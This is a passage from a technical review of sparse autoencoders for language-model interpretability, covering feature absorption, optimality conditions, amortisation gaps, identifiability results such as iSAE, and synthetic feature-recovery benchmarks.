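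When several children are active at once, training can turn out differently. In 12 of 16 synthetic settings, TopK SAEs switched from child latents to a parent latent near the point the formula predicts. In the other four, which had 16 children each, they kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own parts, much as a faithful dictionary would. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) also reports results on nested synthetic features that differ from earlier reports of absorption. The possible reasons it lists include denser inputs, with about eight features active at once, and a stricter definition of success.

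### A condition on every pair of latents

The dog and labrador example assumes particular features, but Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that hold for any data. The loss is that of an L1 SAE with decoder vectors of length 1, except that each input gets the best possible non-negative code instead of one computed by an encoder. At a local minimum, no small change to the dictionary and codes can lower this loss, which limits how latents can relate to each other.

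A small step towards absorption lowers the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. The step subtracts ε times the "labrador" activation from the "dog" activation on each input, and adds ε times the "dog" vector to the "labrador" vector. This lowers the penalty on "dog" by ε times the mean "labrador" activation. It also lengthens the "labrador" vector by about ε cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Rescaling the "labrador" vector to length 1 raises its activations by the same proportion, so the net saving is about ε(1 − cos θ) times the mean "labrador" activation.

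This works as long as "labrador" is never active without "dog". Otherwise, the "dog" activation would become negative on some inputs. Suppose that the largest "labrador" activation without "dog" is M. The "dog" activation would then have to rise by εM on every input, with the constant offset cancelling the effect on the reconstruction. That costs more than the change saves if M is greater than (1 − cos θ) times the mean "labrador" activation, even if "labrador" is active on its own only once. For any two latents i and j, a local minimum therefore requires

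1 − cos θ ≤ (largest activation of j while i is off) / (mean activation of j).

If j is strictly nested inside i, the right-hand side is zero, so the condition holds only if the two decoder vectors are identical. A dictionary with separate "dog" and "labrador" latents that follow the true features is therefore not even a local minimum.

Mutually exclusive latents easily satisfy the condition. If latent j has an activation of 1 on 1% of inputs and is never active together with latent i, the right-hand side is 100, while the left-hand side is at most 2. Independent sparse latents satisfy it for the same reason. Dorrell describes splitting and absorption as two ways of replacing a hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories, such as "labrador" and "dog, but not labrador".

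The full condition covers all the latents together. Each input on which a given latent i is off gives a list of the other latents' activations, each divided by its mean. The values of 1 − cos θ between latent i and the others must be a weighted average of these lists, which means they must lie in the lists' convex hull. A pair can also fail in the opposite way if its vectors are closely aligned and the two latents are never off together.

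Dropping the "labrador" latent doesn't let the dictionary recover the "dog" direction either. A second condition, on what the dictionary leaves out, implies that an optimal "dog" latent must then include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

### The test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on a public L1 SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 65,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the kind of text it was trained on. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of the tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Including rarer latents raised the total to 77 million pairs, still with no violations. A search over a small sample of sets of up to 100 latents also found none.

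Violations did appear when the same SAE received data unlike its training data. Activations from layer 4 produced 146 violating pairs, and those from layer 6 produced 22. French and German Wikipedia and computer code also produced some. For example, a latent that responds to French words inside English text was active on so much of French Wikipedia that some grammar latents were never active without it. On English text, it was almost never active when they were.

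As the theory predicts, no strictly nested pairs appeared on familiar text. Their absence would be surprising if the SAE had faithfully copied a network with many nested features. But the test is lenient. Dorrell notes that a pair can pass if the child is active without the parent on just one token. Latents respond imprecisely, so one stray activation could hide a nested pair. Even at layer 4, where the SAE left 77% of the variance unexplained, only a tiny share of pairs failed.

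The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet all of them without being optimal, let alone correct. The conditions apply to an L1 penalty and ideal codes, but most recent SAEs use TopK or JumpReLU, and all SAEs use an encoder that may not find the best code. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs and in TopK SAEs, so it is not limited to L1.

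### Two latents for one dense feature

Nested features lose their separate latents, but a feature that is active most of the time can end up with two. Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs for Gemma 2 learn latents active on 10% to 50% of inputs. Many of these latents come in pairs with opposite decoder vectors, and the pairs disappear if the SAE allows negative activations.

Dorrell explains this with data that vary along a single line. Apart from a small correction for shrinkage, the L1 penalty for an input is its distance from the constant offset. The best offset is therefore the median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. If a feature is zero on more than half the inputs, the median is zero, all the other values lie on one side of it, and one latent is enough. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of the median, which requires two latents pointing in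 opposite directions.

If a feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 2, a single latent with an offset of 0 has an average activation of 1. With an offset of 1 and two opposite latents, the average total activation falls to 0.5. One latent is active when the feature's value is above 1 and the other when it is below 1, so the second latent is most active when the feature is absent. Neither latent's activation equals the feature's value. Each is active on at most half of the inputs, which is consistent with the upper limit of 50% that Sun and colleagues observed.

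More than two latents would not help, even if the data contained a separate cluster of very high values, because one latent can represent all the values on one side without increasing the loss. An ordinary SAE encoder can compute the ideal codes here exactly, so the result for dense features applies to real L1 SAEs more directly than the result for nested features does.

### One latent for every ray

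With enough spare latents, the L1 penalty favours splitting even when features are independent. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a new latent pointing from the offset to that input could replace both. Its activation would be smaller than the sum of theirs, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two combined.

Dorrell shows that adding a latent can lower the loss whenever some input has a reconstruction error longer than λ/2. Because of shrinkage, a single active latent falls short by exactly λ/2. Two perpendicular active latents each fall short by λ/2, so their combined error is about 0.71λ, which exceeds this threshold. Adding a third latent can therefore lower the loss whenever an input uses two different latents.

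Splitting ends when every input far enough from the offset lies along a decoder vector. Inputs on the same ray from the offset can share a latent, so the final number of latents equals the number of rays. In a toy example with cross-shaped data, only four of 30 latents became active, one for each arm. The conference abstract of *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* therefore concludes, with qualifications, that larger SAEs will eventually stop splitting.

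The end point can't be reached for realistic data. Suppose the data has 100 on-off features, with at most three active at once and none active in most inputs. If every combination occurs and no two share a direction, there are 166,750 rays. If the features also vary in strength, nearly every input with two or more active features has its own ray.

As Bricken and colleagues conjectured, an unlimited dictionary would converge, at least under an L1 penalty, but it would converge to a list of the inputs in the dataset rather than a list of the network's features. Till's argument seems more accurate here, because the limiting dictionary gives combinations of independent features their own latents.

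A real SAE has a limited number of latents, so it has to use them where they reduce the loss most. Two independent features that are each active on 1% of inputs occur together on only 0.01%. A "labrador" feature that is active on 1% of inputs always occurs with "dog", so merging their directions reduces the L1 penalty a hundred times as often and needs no extra latent. Nested features are therefore likely to lose their separate latents long before independent ones do.

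### Training several levels at once

If minimising the loss produces the wrong dictionary, the natural remedy is to change the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this by training several nested SAEs together. They arrange the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of increasing sizes. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of the errors at all levels.

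Suppose the inner level contains only the "dog" latent, and the outer level adds "labrador". For a labrador, the inner level's squared error is 1 if "dog" is active and 2 if it stays off, because the inner level then reconstructs nothing. With an L1 penalty at both levels, absorption would lower the total loss only if λ were above roughly 0.6, and a penalty that large would shrink every activation by about 0.3. At ordinary penalties, "dog" should therefore stay active.

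Bussmann and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with a known tree of features. An ordinary SAE showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree almost perfectly. They then looked at a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words, including names. In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names without such exceptions.

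The Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents and five levels, the smallest with 2,048. With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent to represent each first letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. It was also better at isolating and removing known concepts. Chen and colleagues' GBA had an even lower absorption score on the same model, but it used many more active latents, and less sparse SAEs tend to show less absorption anyway.

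The measured drawbacks were small. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Slightly worse reconstruction is expected because the extra loss terms rule out solutions that ordinary SAEs use to reduce their error.

A less visible drawback is that the inner levels are themselves narrow SAEs. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow SAEs mix correlated features into the same latent, and that Matryoshka SAEs do this more than ordinary ones. For example, if a fifth of dogs are labradors, the best direction for a lone "dog" latent tilts about 13 degrees towards "labrador". Changing the relative weights of the levels can balance this mixing against absorption, but eliminates neither.

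The researcher chooses the sizes of the levels, which may not match the hierarchy in the network. If "dog" and "labrador" both fall within the first 2,048 latents, no fixed level separates them, so the usual pressure towards absorption returns. Sampling the sizes at random during training avoids this, but fixed sizes scored slightly better on Gemma-2-2B. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested loss does not guarantee the same latents across training runs.

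*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead changes the encoder to select latents one at a time, as matching pursuit does, so that each choice can depend on what the earlier latents left unexplained.

### Whether better training would help

For strictly nested features and an L1 penalty, an SAE trained to the optimum would still miss the hierarchy. A better optimiser would make this worse, because the absorbed dictionary has a lower loss than the faithful one. More data would help only if it contained exceptions to the nesting, and a few exceptions may weaken the absorption without removing it. Repeated runs could converge to the same absorbed dictionary, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Making the SAE wider usually increases the pressure toward absorption, although there is some evidence that parent latents can return in very wide SAEs.

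The true value of "dog" can still be recovered from the absorbed dictionary, since it equals the "dog" activation plus 1/√2 times the "labrador" activation. But with hundreds of breeds, a reader would have to know which latents to add and with what weights. Someone who looked only at the "dog" latent's strongest examples would see only dogs and might never notice that labradors were missing. This is a serious weakness if the latent is meant to detect every case of some behaviour, such as deception.

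This assumes that the network stores "dog" and "labrador" as separate features. If it treated labradors as a single unit with its own direction, a latent along a₁ + a₂ would be correct. The loss favours that latent either way, so finding it in an SAE is weak evidence about how the network stores labradors. Chanin and colleagues' experiment with "short" is more informative. The probe's S direction was the same for all words, and removing it from the "short" latent eliminated that latent's effect on the answer. This suggests that the model uses the shared S direction for "short" as well, and that the hole in the S latent comes from the SAE.

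## Why the right dictionary can still give the wrong activations

If training avoids absorption and every decoder vector points exactly along a true feature, the SAE still has to compute how strongly each feature is active on a given input. Its encoder does this with one matrix multiplication and one activation function, which isn't enough even for the three vectors at 120 degrees.

### Two formulas for one latent

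The true code (1, 0.2, 0) gives the point x = a₁ + 0.2a₂, or about (0.9, 0.17). A ReLU encoder with no offset, whose rows equal the decoder vectors, computes the dot products 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6 and returns (0.9, 0, 0). The first activation is too small and the second feature is missing. The dictionary is exact, and x determines the code because at least one feature is inactive. The error comes from interference, since the encoder computes z₁ − (z₂ + z₃)/2 for the first latent instead of z₁.

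Changing the encoder weights can't solve the problem. For a point with coordinates (p, q), the correct value of z₁ is p + q/√3 when features 1 and 2 are active, and p − q/√3 when features 1 and 3 are active. A ReLU unit applies a single linear formula wherever it is active, so it can match at most one of these formulas. TopK and JumpReLU have the same limitation, since they also pass the linear value through unchanged when a latent is active.

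An encoder's error can go unnoticed, though. With the row (1, 1/√3), the first latent is exact unless features 1 and 3 are active together. On the true code (1, 0, 0.8), it returns 0.2 instead of 1. If the training data never contained that pair, it would not reveal the error. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, with three features in two dimensions and one pair held out during training. Even an SAE trained on the true codes failed on the held-out pair, while solving for each code separately recovered all three features.

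One hidden layer is enough to fix the example. The correct activation is ReLU(p + |q|/√3), and |q| is ReLU(q) + ReLU(−q).

### The amortisation gap

Amortised inference means learning one function that computes the codes for all inputs, instead of solving a separate problem for each. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss of quality compared with the best sparse code. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

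O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a one-pass encoder can't meet this standard under superposition, even when the true codes are recoverable in principle. They assume that any two features can be active together. Let wᵢ be the encoder row of latent i, and leave out the offset. The proof then takes three steps:

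1. When feature i is active alone with value 1, latent i must output 1, so wᵢ · aᵢ = 1.
2. When feature j is also active with value 1, latent i must still output 1, so wᵢ · aⱼ = 0.
3. This holds for every pair, so WA is the n-by-n identity matrix, which has rank n. But W has only d columns, so WA has rank at most d, which is less than n.

O'Neill and colleagues point out that this worst-case result concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code, and doesn't contradict earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder usually finds the right active features when codes are random. The result also assumes that the encoder must recover each feature's value, not just whether the feature is active. If features were only on or off, a unit that output 1 above a threshold of ½ and 0 below it would make no mistakes as long as the interference stayed below ½. The theorem therefore shows that a gap exists,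 but not whether it matters in practice.

### How large the error is

If the encoder's rows are the true directions scaled to length 1, the error in a latent is no larger than the interference from the other active features. The ReLU can't increase the error because zᵢ is never negative. The error is therefore at most the coherence times the sum of the other active values. In the example, the bound for the first latent is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which equals its actual error.

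*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives an upper bound that also depends on coherence and sparsity, and a lower bound that comes from unstable encoder–decoder dynamics. Roughly, decoding a code and encoding the result may not give the code back. For example, (1, 0.2, 0) comes back as (0.9, 0, 0). The paper proposes an extra loss term that rewards self-consistency, which improved recovery in experiments on synthetic and real data. But self-consistency in this sense can't be sufficient, because the wrong code (0.9, 0, 0) decodes to (0.9, 0), which the encoder maps back to (0.9, 0, 0).

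Bounds based on coherence are also very loose for large dictionaries. If 60 features are active with value 1 in a random dictionary with d = 768 and a coherence of 0.2, the bound allows an error of about 12 in each latent. The typical error is only about √(59/768), or 0.28, because the overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) showed that a one-pass encoder approximately recovers the code if its weights are highly incoherent, and that recovery improves as the code gets sparser.

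An error of 0.28 on a value of 1 is still substantial, and such errors show up in experiments. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 3,072 random features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active per input. The decoder vectors of a ReLU SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.983 with the true directions, but the average correlation between its activations and the true values was only 0.833. Choi and colleagues then kept the dictionary fixed and solved for each input's activations separately. This raised the correlation to 0.975 and the share of variance explained from 66% to 89%. For a TopK SAE, the correlation rose from 0.862 to 0.947.

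### Encoders that take several steps

The iterative methods of classical sparse coding avoid the rank argument because they use the dictionary repeatedly on the same input. One common method, ISTA, starts with an empty code and repeats the update

c ← ReLU(c + η(Dᵀ(x − Dc) − λ/2))

where η is a step size and λ is the weight of the L1 penalty. In the first round c is zero, so the update reduces to ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ/2). This is just an SAE encoder with the decoder vectors as its rows and a negative offset. Later rounds look at what the current code fails to explain, which lets the latents correct for one another's interference. FISTA is a faster version of the same method.

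Matching pursuit updates one latent at a time. For the point x = a₁ + 0.2a₂, it first chooses a₁ with an activation of 0.9, leaving the residual (0, 0.17). It then chooses a₂, the best match for that residual, with an activation of 0.15. Returning to each latent raises a₁'s activation to 0.975 and then a₂'s to 0.1875. Each further round of these two updates cuts the error by a factor of four, so the code approaches (1, 0.2, 0). Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen latents at every step, so it gets the exact answer after two choices.

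*From Flat to Hierarchical* restates two classical guarantees for this method, which its SAE (MP-SAE) uses to select latents. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the vector just chosen, and it keeps getting shorter as long as any dictionary vector overlaps with it. Neither guarantee implies that the chosen latents are the right ones.

O'Neill and colleagues found that better encoders recovered the true codes more accurately. Their tests used 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. With the true dictionary fixed, codes from an encoder with a hidden layer had a nearly 10% higher correlation with the true codes than an SAE's did. Optimising each code separately did better still. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by about 10% on both the dictionary and the codes.

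Results on language models are less consistent. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 vectors on one layer of GPT-2. They used GPT-4o to describe a sample of latents and test the descriptions on new text. The encoder with a hidden layer had a median F1 score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both an ordinary SAE and an iterative encoder. They attribute the iterative encoder's low score to poor tuning and do not explain the hidden layer's advantage. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* cites an evaluation on Gemma-2-2B in which MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better than one-pass SAEs but were worse at detecting known concepts from a few latents. The MP-SAEs also took much longer to train, and the evaluator advised against them as a first choice for interpretability.

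Simply replacing the encoder with a solver can also destabilise training. Choi and colleagues did this for Pythia-160M, using FISTA and a dictionary of 12,288 vectors, and 9,767 of them died. The high L1 penalty needed to keep the codes sparse shrank the activations used to update the dictionary. Refitting the active latents without the penalty removed all the dead ones and raised the explained variance from 69% to 92%, but left 3,191 near-duplicates. A further penalty on similar vectors that are active together eliminated those. With the full method, results were also more consistent across runs than with ordinary SAEs, but training took more computation, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models.

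### A better solver needs a good dictionary

Solving for each code helps only if the dictionary is roughly right. When Choi and colleagues increased the number of features to 12,288, the TopK SAE's decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.18 with the true ones. The correlation between its codes and the true codes was 0.023 both before and after solving for each code.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also concluded that learning the dictionary is the main bottleneck. FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly for up to 10,000 features when it was given the true dictionary, with a correlation of at least 0.95. It did little better than the SAEs' own encoders when it used the dictionaries the SAEs had learned, because many decoder vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions.

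However, the two problems are connected during training. Each update to the dictionary depends on the current codes, so errors in the encoder's codes also distort the dictionary's updates. This may be why Choi and colleagues got better results by solving for each code throughout training, in settings where doing so afterwards made no difference.

### Agreement between runs

Since the true codes of a real network are unknown, Nelson and colleagues study stability instead. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, two independently trained copies have nearly the same decoder vectors and nearly the same codes on almost every input. The comparison may reorder the latents of one copy and flip their signs, but the same reordering and flips must work for the decoder vectors and all the codes. The definition doesn't limit how large the remaining differences may be, so the value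 of a near-identifiability theorem depends on how tightly it bounds them.

Their impossibility theorem shows that agreement on the dictionary is not enough. In the simplest case, a dictionary contains four vectors in a plane:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5, (1, 2)/√5

The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two dictionary vectors, and also 0.745 times the sum of the last two. Both codes reconstruct the point exactly with two active latents, so two SAEs could share this dictionary and still represent the point with entirely different latents.

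For any number k of active latents from two up to d, the theorem constructs a dictionary with at least k + 2 vectors that has the same defect. Every continuous encoder for this dictionary has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs, provided that the data ever use the ambiguous plane. The theorem proves only that such dictionaries exist, although the paper's abstract describes its theory as showing that SAEs are highly unstable. All the vectors in the constructed dictionary lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so with k = 40 and d = 768 it could not reconstruct ordinary activations. The alternative encoder may also use negative activations and need not be one-pass.

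### Conditions on the codes that occur

To rule out such cases, Nelson and colleagues adapt restricted isometry, which requires a dictionary to nearly preserve the length of sparse codes. Their approximate version considers only supports that occur in the data. For any two inputs, restricted isometry must hold, with some constant δ below 1, for every code that uses only latents active on at least one of them. This excludes the four vectors in a plane as soon as two different pairs are in use, because the two pairs include at least three vectors, and any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

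The theorem also makes assumptions about the data and the SAEs:

- **Richness.** For each latent, two of the observed supports have that latent and no other in common. Any two latents must also appear in some pair of supports that don't overlap.
- **Diversity.** On each observed support, the codes fill a region of positive volume in k dimensions, so the active latents vary separately.
- **Accuracy.** The reconstruction error is below a fixed limit on every input.

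Under these conditions, the two dictionaries differ by at most a constant times the largest reconstruction error ε, and so do their codes. The proof follows Hillar and Sommer's in matching the subspaces that the two dictionaries use and intersecting them to isolate single latents, but it allows for reconstruction error.

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help them write the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, and found that the original diversity assumption was too weak. The inputs used to match two subspaces must share a support in both SAEs, but the original assumption guaranteed this in only one. They strengthened the assumption and repaired the proof. Lean has checked the main argument from there on, and the work in Lean also showed that the requirement for non-overlapping supports is unnecessary.

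### How far the guarantee reaches

The accuracy condition is extremely strict. In the best case, with δ = 0, it requires

ε ≤ ζ / (24√k)

where ζ measures how diverse the codes on one support are and can't exceed the length of the longest code. The experiments scale inputs to length 1, so ζ is at most about 1. With 40 active latents, the error must then stay below 0.007 on every input. On Pythia-160M, the SAEs in the paper have mean squared errors between 0.148 and 0.179, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.4. That is roughly 60 times too large, so the theorem doesn't apply to these SAEs.

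Even where it applies, the guarantee covers only agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that meeting their condition doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the features that generated the data. With nested features such as "dog" and "labrador", the faithful dictionary doesn't meet the richness condition, because any two supports that share "labrador" also share "dog". The absorbed dictionary can meet it, so two runs could satisfy every condition and agree closely on the wrong dictionary.

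### The identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to a TopK SAE. The first, AbsTopK, keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so that a single latent can replace two with opposite vectors. The second adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards approximate restricted isometry. With both changes, they call the model iSAE. The third replaces the encoder with five rounds of

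c ← AbsTopK(Sc + W(x − b))

where S is a learned matrix that lets latents influence one another and b is the offset. This version is called iSAE-ME, for multistep encoding.

For a set of latents that could be active together, the penalty sums each latent's squared cosine similarities with the others, then averages these sums over the set. For 80 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the expected value is 79/768, or about 0.10. On Pythia-160M, the value was 0.183 for TopK and 0.114 for iSAE, so the penalty made latents that are active together almost as dissimilar as random directions. However, a low average doesn't guarantee a small δ, because δ depends on the worst combination of latents.

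The table compares SAEs on synthetic data with 4,096 random features and on Pythia-160M. Each SAE has 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. Decoder similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched latents in two runs. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Code difference is the distance between the two codes relative to their average length.

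| Data | SAE | Squared error | Decoder similarity | Overlap | Code difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.882 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.557 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.558 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.020 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
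| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |

The synthetic results show good dictionaries with poor codes. Two AbsTopK runs had nearly the same decoder vectors, but fewer than half of the latents active in either run were active in both. When Nelson and colleagues applied orthogonal matching pursuit to the same dictionaries, this overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914. The multistep encoder closed the rest of the gap.

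The comparison with TopK is less fair. The synthetic features take positive and negative values, so a TopK SAE would need two latents for each feature and has only enough for one. AbsTopK needs only one because its latents can also be negative. This advantage should disappear if the features of real networks are non-negative, as SAE research usually assumes, and AbsTopK did reconstruct slightly worse than TopK on Pythia-160M.

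On real activations, including those from the image model DINOv2, no version improved on TopK in both squared error and overlap. AbsTopK and iSAE were more stable but less accurate, while iSAE-ME was more accurate but had less overlap. iSAE-ME's code difference was smaller than TopK's on Pythia-160M but slightly larger on DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes from optimisation, since iSAE-ME's encoder is powerful enough to reconstruct well.

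Orthogonal matching pursuit also behaved differently on real data, where it reduced the overlap between runs from 0.631 to 0.398 for AbsTopK on Pythia-160M. This may be because a small difference between two dictionaries can change which latent a greedy method picks first, and every later choice depends on that one. A one-pass encoder doesn't pick latents in sequence, so it may be more consistent between runs even if its activations are no more correct.

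The multistep encoder increased training time on Pythia-160M only from about four hours to five. It may be harder to use at larger widths, because S has an entry for every pair of latents. That is about 17 million entries for 4,096 latents, but 4.3 billion for 65,536.

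## Experiments in which the true features are known

Nelson and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues in their simulations, could compare codes with the ground truth only on synthetic data. These experiments all have nearly the same design. A researcher draws n random feature directions in d dimensions, with n usually larger than d, and generates each input by activating a few features and adding up their directions. The SAE is trained only on these sums, and the researcher then compares its decoder vectors with the original directions.

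### The 2022 interim report

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran an influential early version of this experiment in 2022 and described it in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report from the AI company Conjecture. They used twice as many features as dimensions. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and correlated the features' activity. They trained a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and decoder vectors of length 1.

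The SAE recovered the true directions. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might find other directions that reconstructed the data just as well. With as many latents as features, the SAE recovered the features well at penalty weights between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. Below that range, it could still reconstruct the data accurately, but its decoder vectors no longer matched the features.

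Recovery was also nearly complete with up to eight times as many latents as features, though wider dictionaries needed a larger penalty. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem guarantees nothing at twice the true width, so this was useful evidence that extra latents need not harm recovery. But when the researchers applied the method to a small transformer trained on Wikipedia, they got results so unlike the synthetic ones that they could not tell whether the SAE had found the transformer's features.

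### How to score a match

The Conjecture report measured recovery by mean maximum cosine similarity. For each true direction aᵢ, this score takes the decoder vector dⱼ with the highest cosine similarity, then averages over the n features:

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, dⱼ)

A perfect dictionary scores 1. Extra latents don't lower the score, because only the best match for each feature counts. The recovery rate, an alternative that looks stricter, is the share of features whose best match exceeds a threshold, often 0.9.

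How strict a cosine similarity test is depends on its threshold. If two features lie along perpendicular unit vectors a₁ and a₂, a latent exactly halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. At a threshold of 0.7, this merged latent would count as recovering both features. Even at 0.9, a latent along a₁ + 0.48a₂ would match a₁. To prevent one latent from counting twice, some researchers match latents and features one to one.

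Random vectors can also match true features by chance, especially in spaces with few dimensions. With 16,000 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best match to a given direction has an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.15. With 128 random vectors in eight dimensions, the best match is typically about 0.83, and about 11% of features would pass a threshold of 0.9 without any training.

### The Linear Representation Bench

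Tang and colleagues built the synthetic benchmark mentioned earlier, the Linear Representation Bench, to fit the assumptions of their theory. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is active on 1% of inputs, and no two feature directions have a dot product above 0.1. The SAEs have 16,000 latents. The score compares the true directions with encoder rows instead of decoder vectors.

The table gives the results. The mean best match and the number of active latents are for training without anchoring, a technique explained below.

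| SAE | Features recovered | Recovered with anchoring | Mean best match | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 2,787 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 1,572 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 54 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 65 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.982 | 59 |

This ReLU SAE used nearly 2,800 latents to represent about ten features, so any sparsity penalty it had was far too weak. Its mean best match is barely above the 0.15 expected by chance. This doesn't mean that ReLU SAEs in general can't recover features, since one did much better with a suitable penalty in the Conjecture experiment.

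TopK's recovery rate also depends on K, the number of active latents. In a separate experiment, it recovered every feature with K = 32, 93.9% with K = 64 and 86.7% with K = 128. Features don't have to be extremely rare to be recovered. TopK still recovered 98.8% of them when each was active on 10% of inputs, with about 100 active at a time. (The paper labels the 10% setting its sparsest, but the row labelled 0.01 repeats the results in the table above, so the labels must give the probability that a feature is active.) This result doesn't contradict the examples in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, because recovering directions is easier than recovering codes. But it suggests that dictionaries can be recovered under weaker conditions than those assumed by theorems limited to one active feature at a time.

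Feature anchoring adds a penalty that keeps a few latents close to directions the researcher already knows. Tang and colleagues hoped that fixing part of the dictionary would leave fewer wrong solutions for the rest. On this benchmark, anchoring improved TopK by less than three percentage points. On image embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, anchoring 30 latents raised TopK's score from 0% to 24%. The targets there were average embeddings of ImageNet classes, which may not be features of the network. The averages for similar classes may also lie close together, so a latent anchored to one breed of dog might count as a match for another.

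The reported numbers can't be right for the experiment in which anchoring seems to have its largest effect, which used ReLU SAEs and 100 anchored latents. For 800 features, the January 2026 version of the paper reports 100% recovery with a mean best match of 0.436, which is impossible at the thresholds of 0.9 or 0.95 that it gives as typical.

No other single threshold fits the results either. Without anchoring, the SAE for 800 features has a mean best match of 0.361 and 0% recovery, so the threshold must be at least 0.361. With anchoring and 1,000 features, the mean is 0.292 and recovery is 85.5%, so the threshold must be below 0.342.

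### Too few latents

The Linear Representation Bench gives an SAE sixteen latents per feature. An SAE for a language model probably has fewer latents than the model has features, and those features are correlated. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues reduced this situation to two perpendicular features and an SAE with one latent. Ideally, the latent would follow the more common feature and ignore the other. It did so when the two features were independent, and the SAE's constant offset took on the average value of the second feature.

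When the second feature occurred only with the first, on a fifth of the first feature's inputs, the latent mixed the two, tilting by roughly the amount calculated earlier for dogs and labradors. A stronger L1 penalty made no difference because the mixed latent was active on exactly the same inputs as a pure one.

Negatively correlated features also mix. Suppose the second feature is active on 10% of the inputs that contain the first and on 20% of the others. For inputs without the first feature, the best constant guess for the second is 0.2. When the first is active, the best guess drops to 0.1, so the first feature's latent reduces the error by subtracting 0.1 of the second feature. The trained latent did acquire such a negative component. Most pairs of topics in ordinary text rarely occur together, so a narrow SAE could pick up many small negative components unrelated to what its latents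 seem to represent.

Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in narrow SAEs. When the features were merely correlated, an SAE with two latents recovered both.

Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If an old latent's decoder vector had included part of a missing feature's direction, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old decoder vectors moved within the space spanned by the new ones, subtracted the movement expected for random vectors, and compared the result with that for an SAE trained for just as long without extra latents. The effect was largest at widths of 4,096 and below but still present at 65,536.

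In one case, adding a latent for style sheet links in web pages mainly changed an old latent for the "rel" attribute, which such links use. This is consistent with hedging, but it doesn't prove that the network has two separate features, because the old latent might also shift if the new one merely split off some of its inputs.

### The wrong number of active latents

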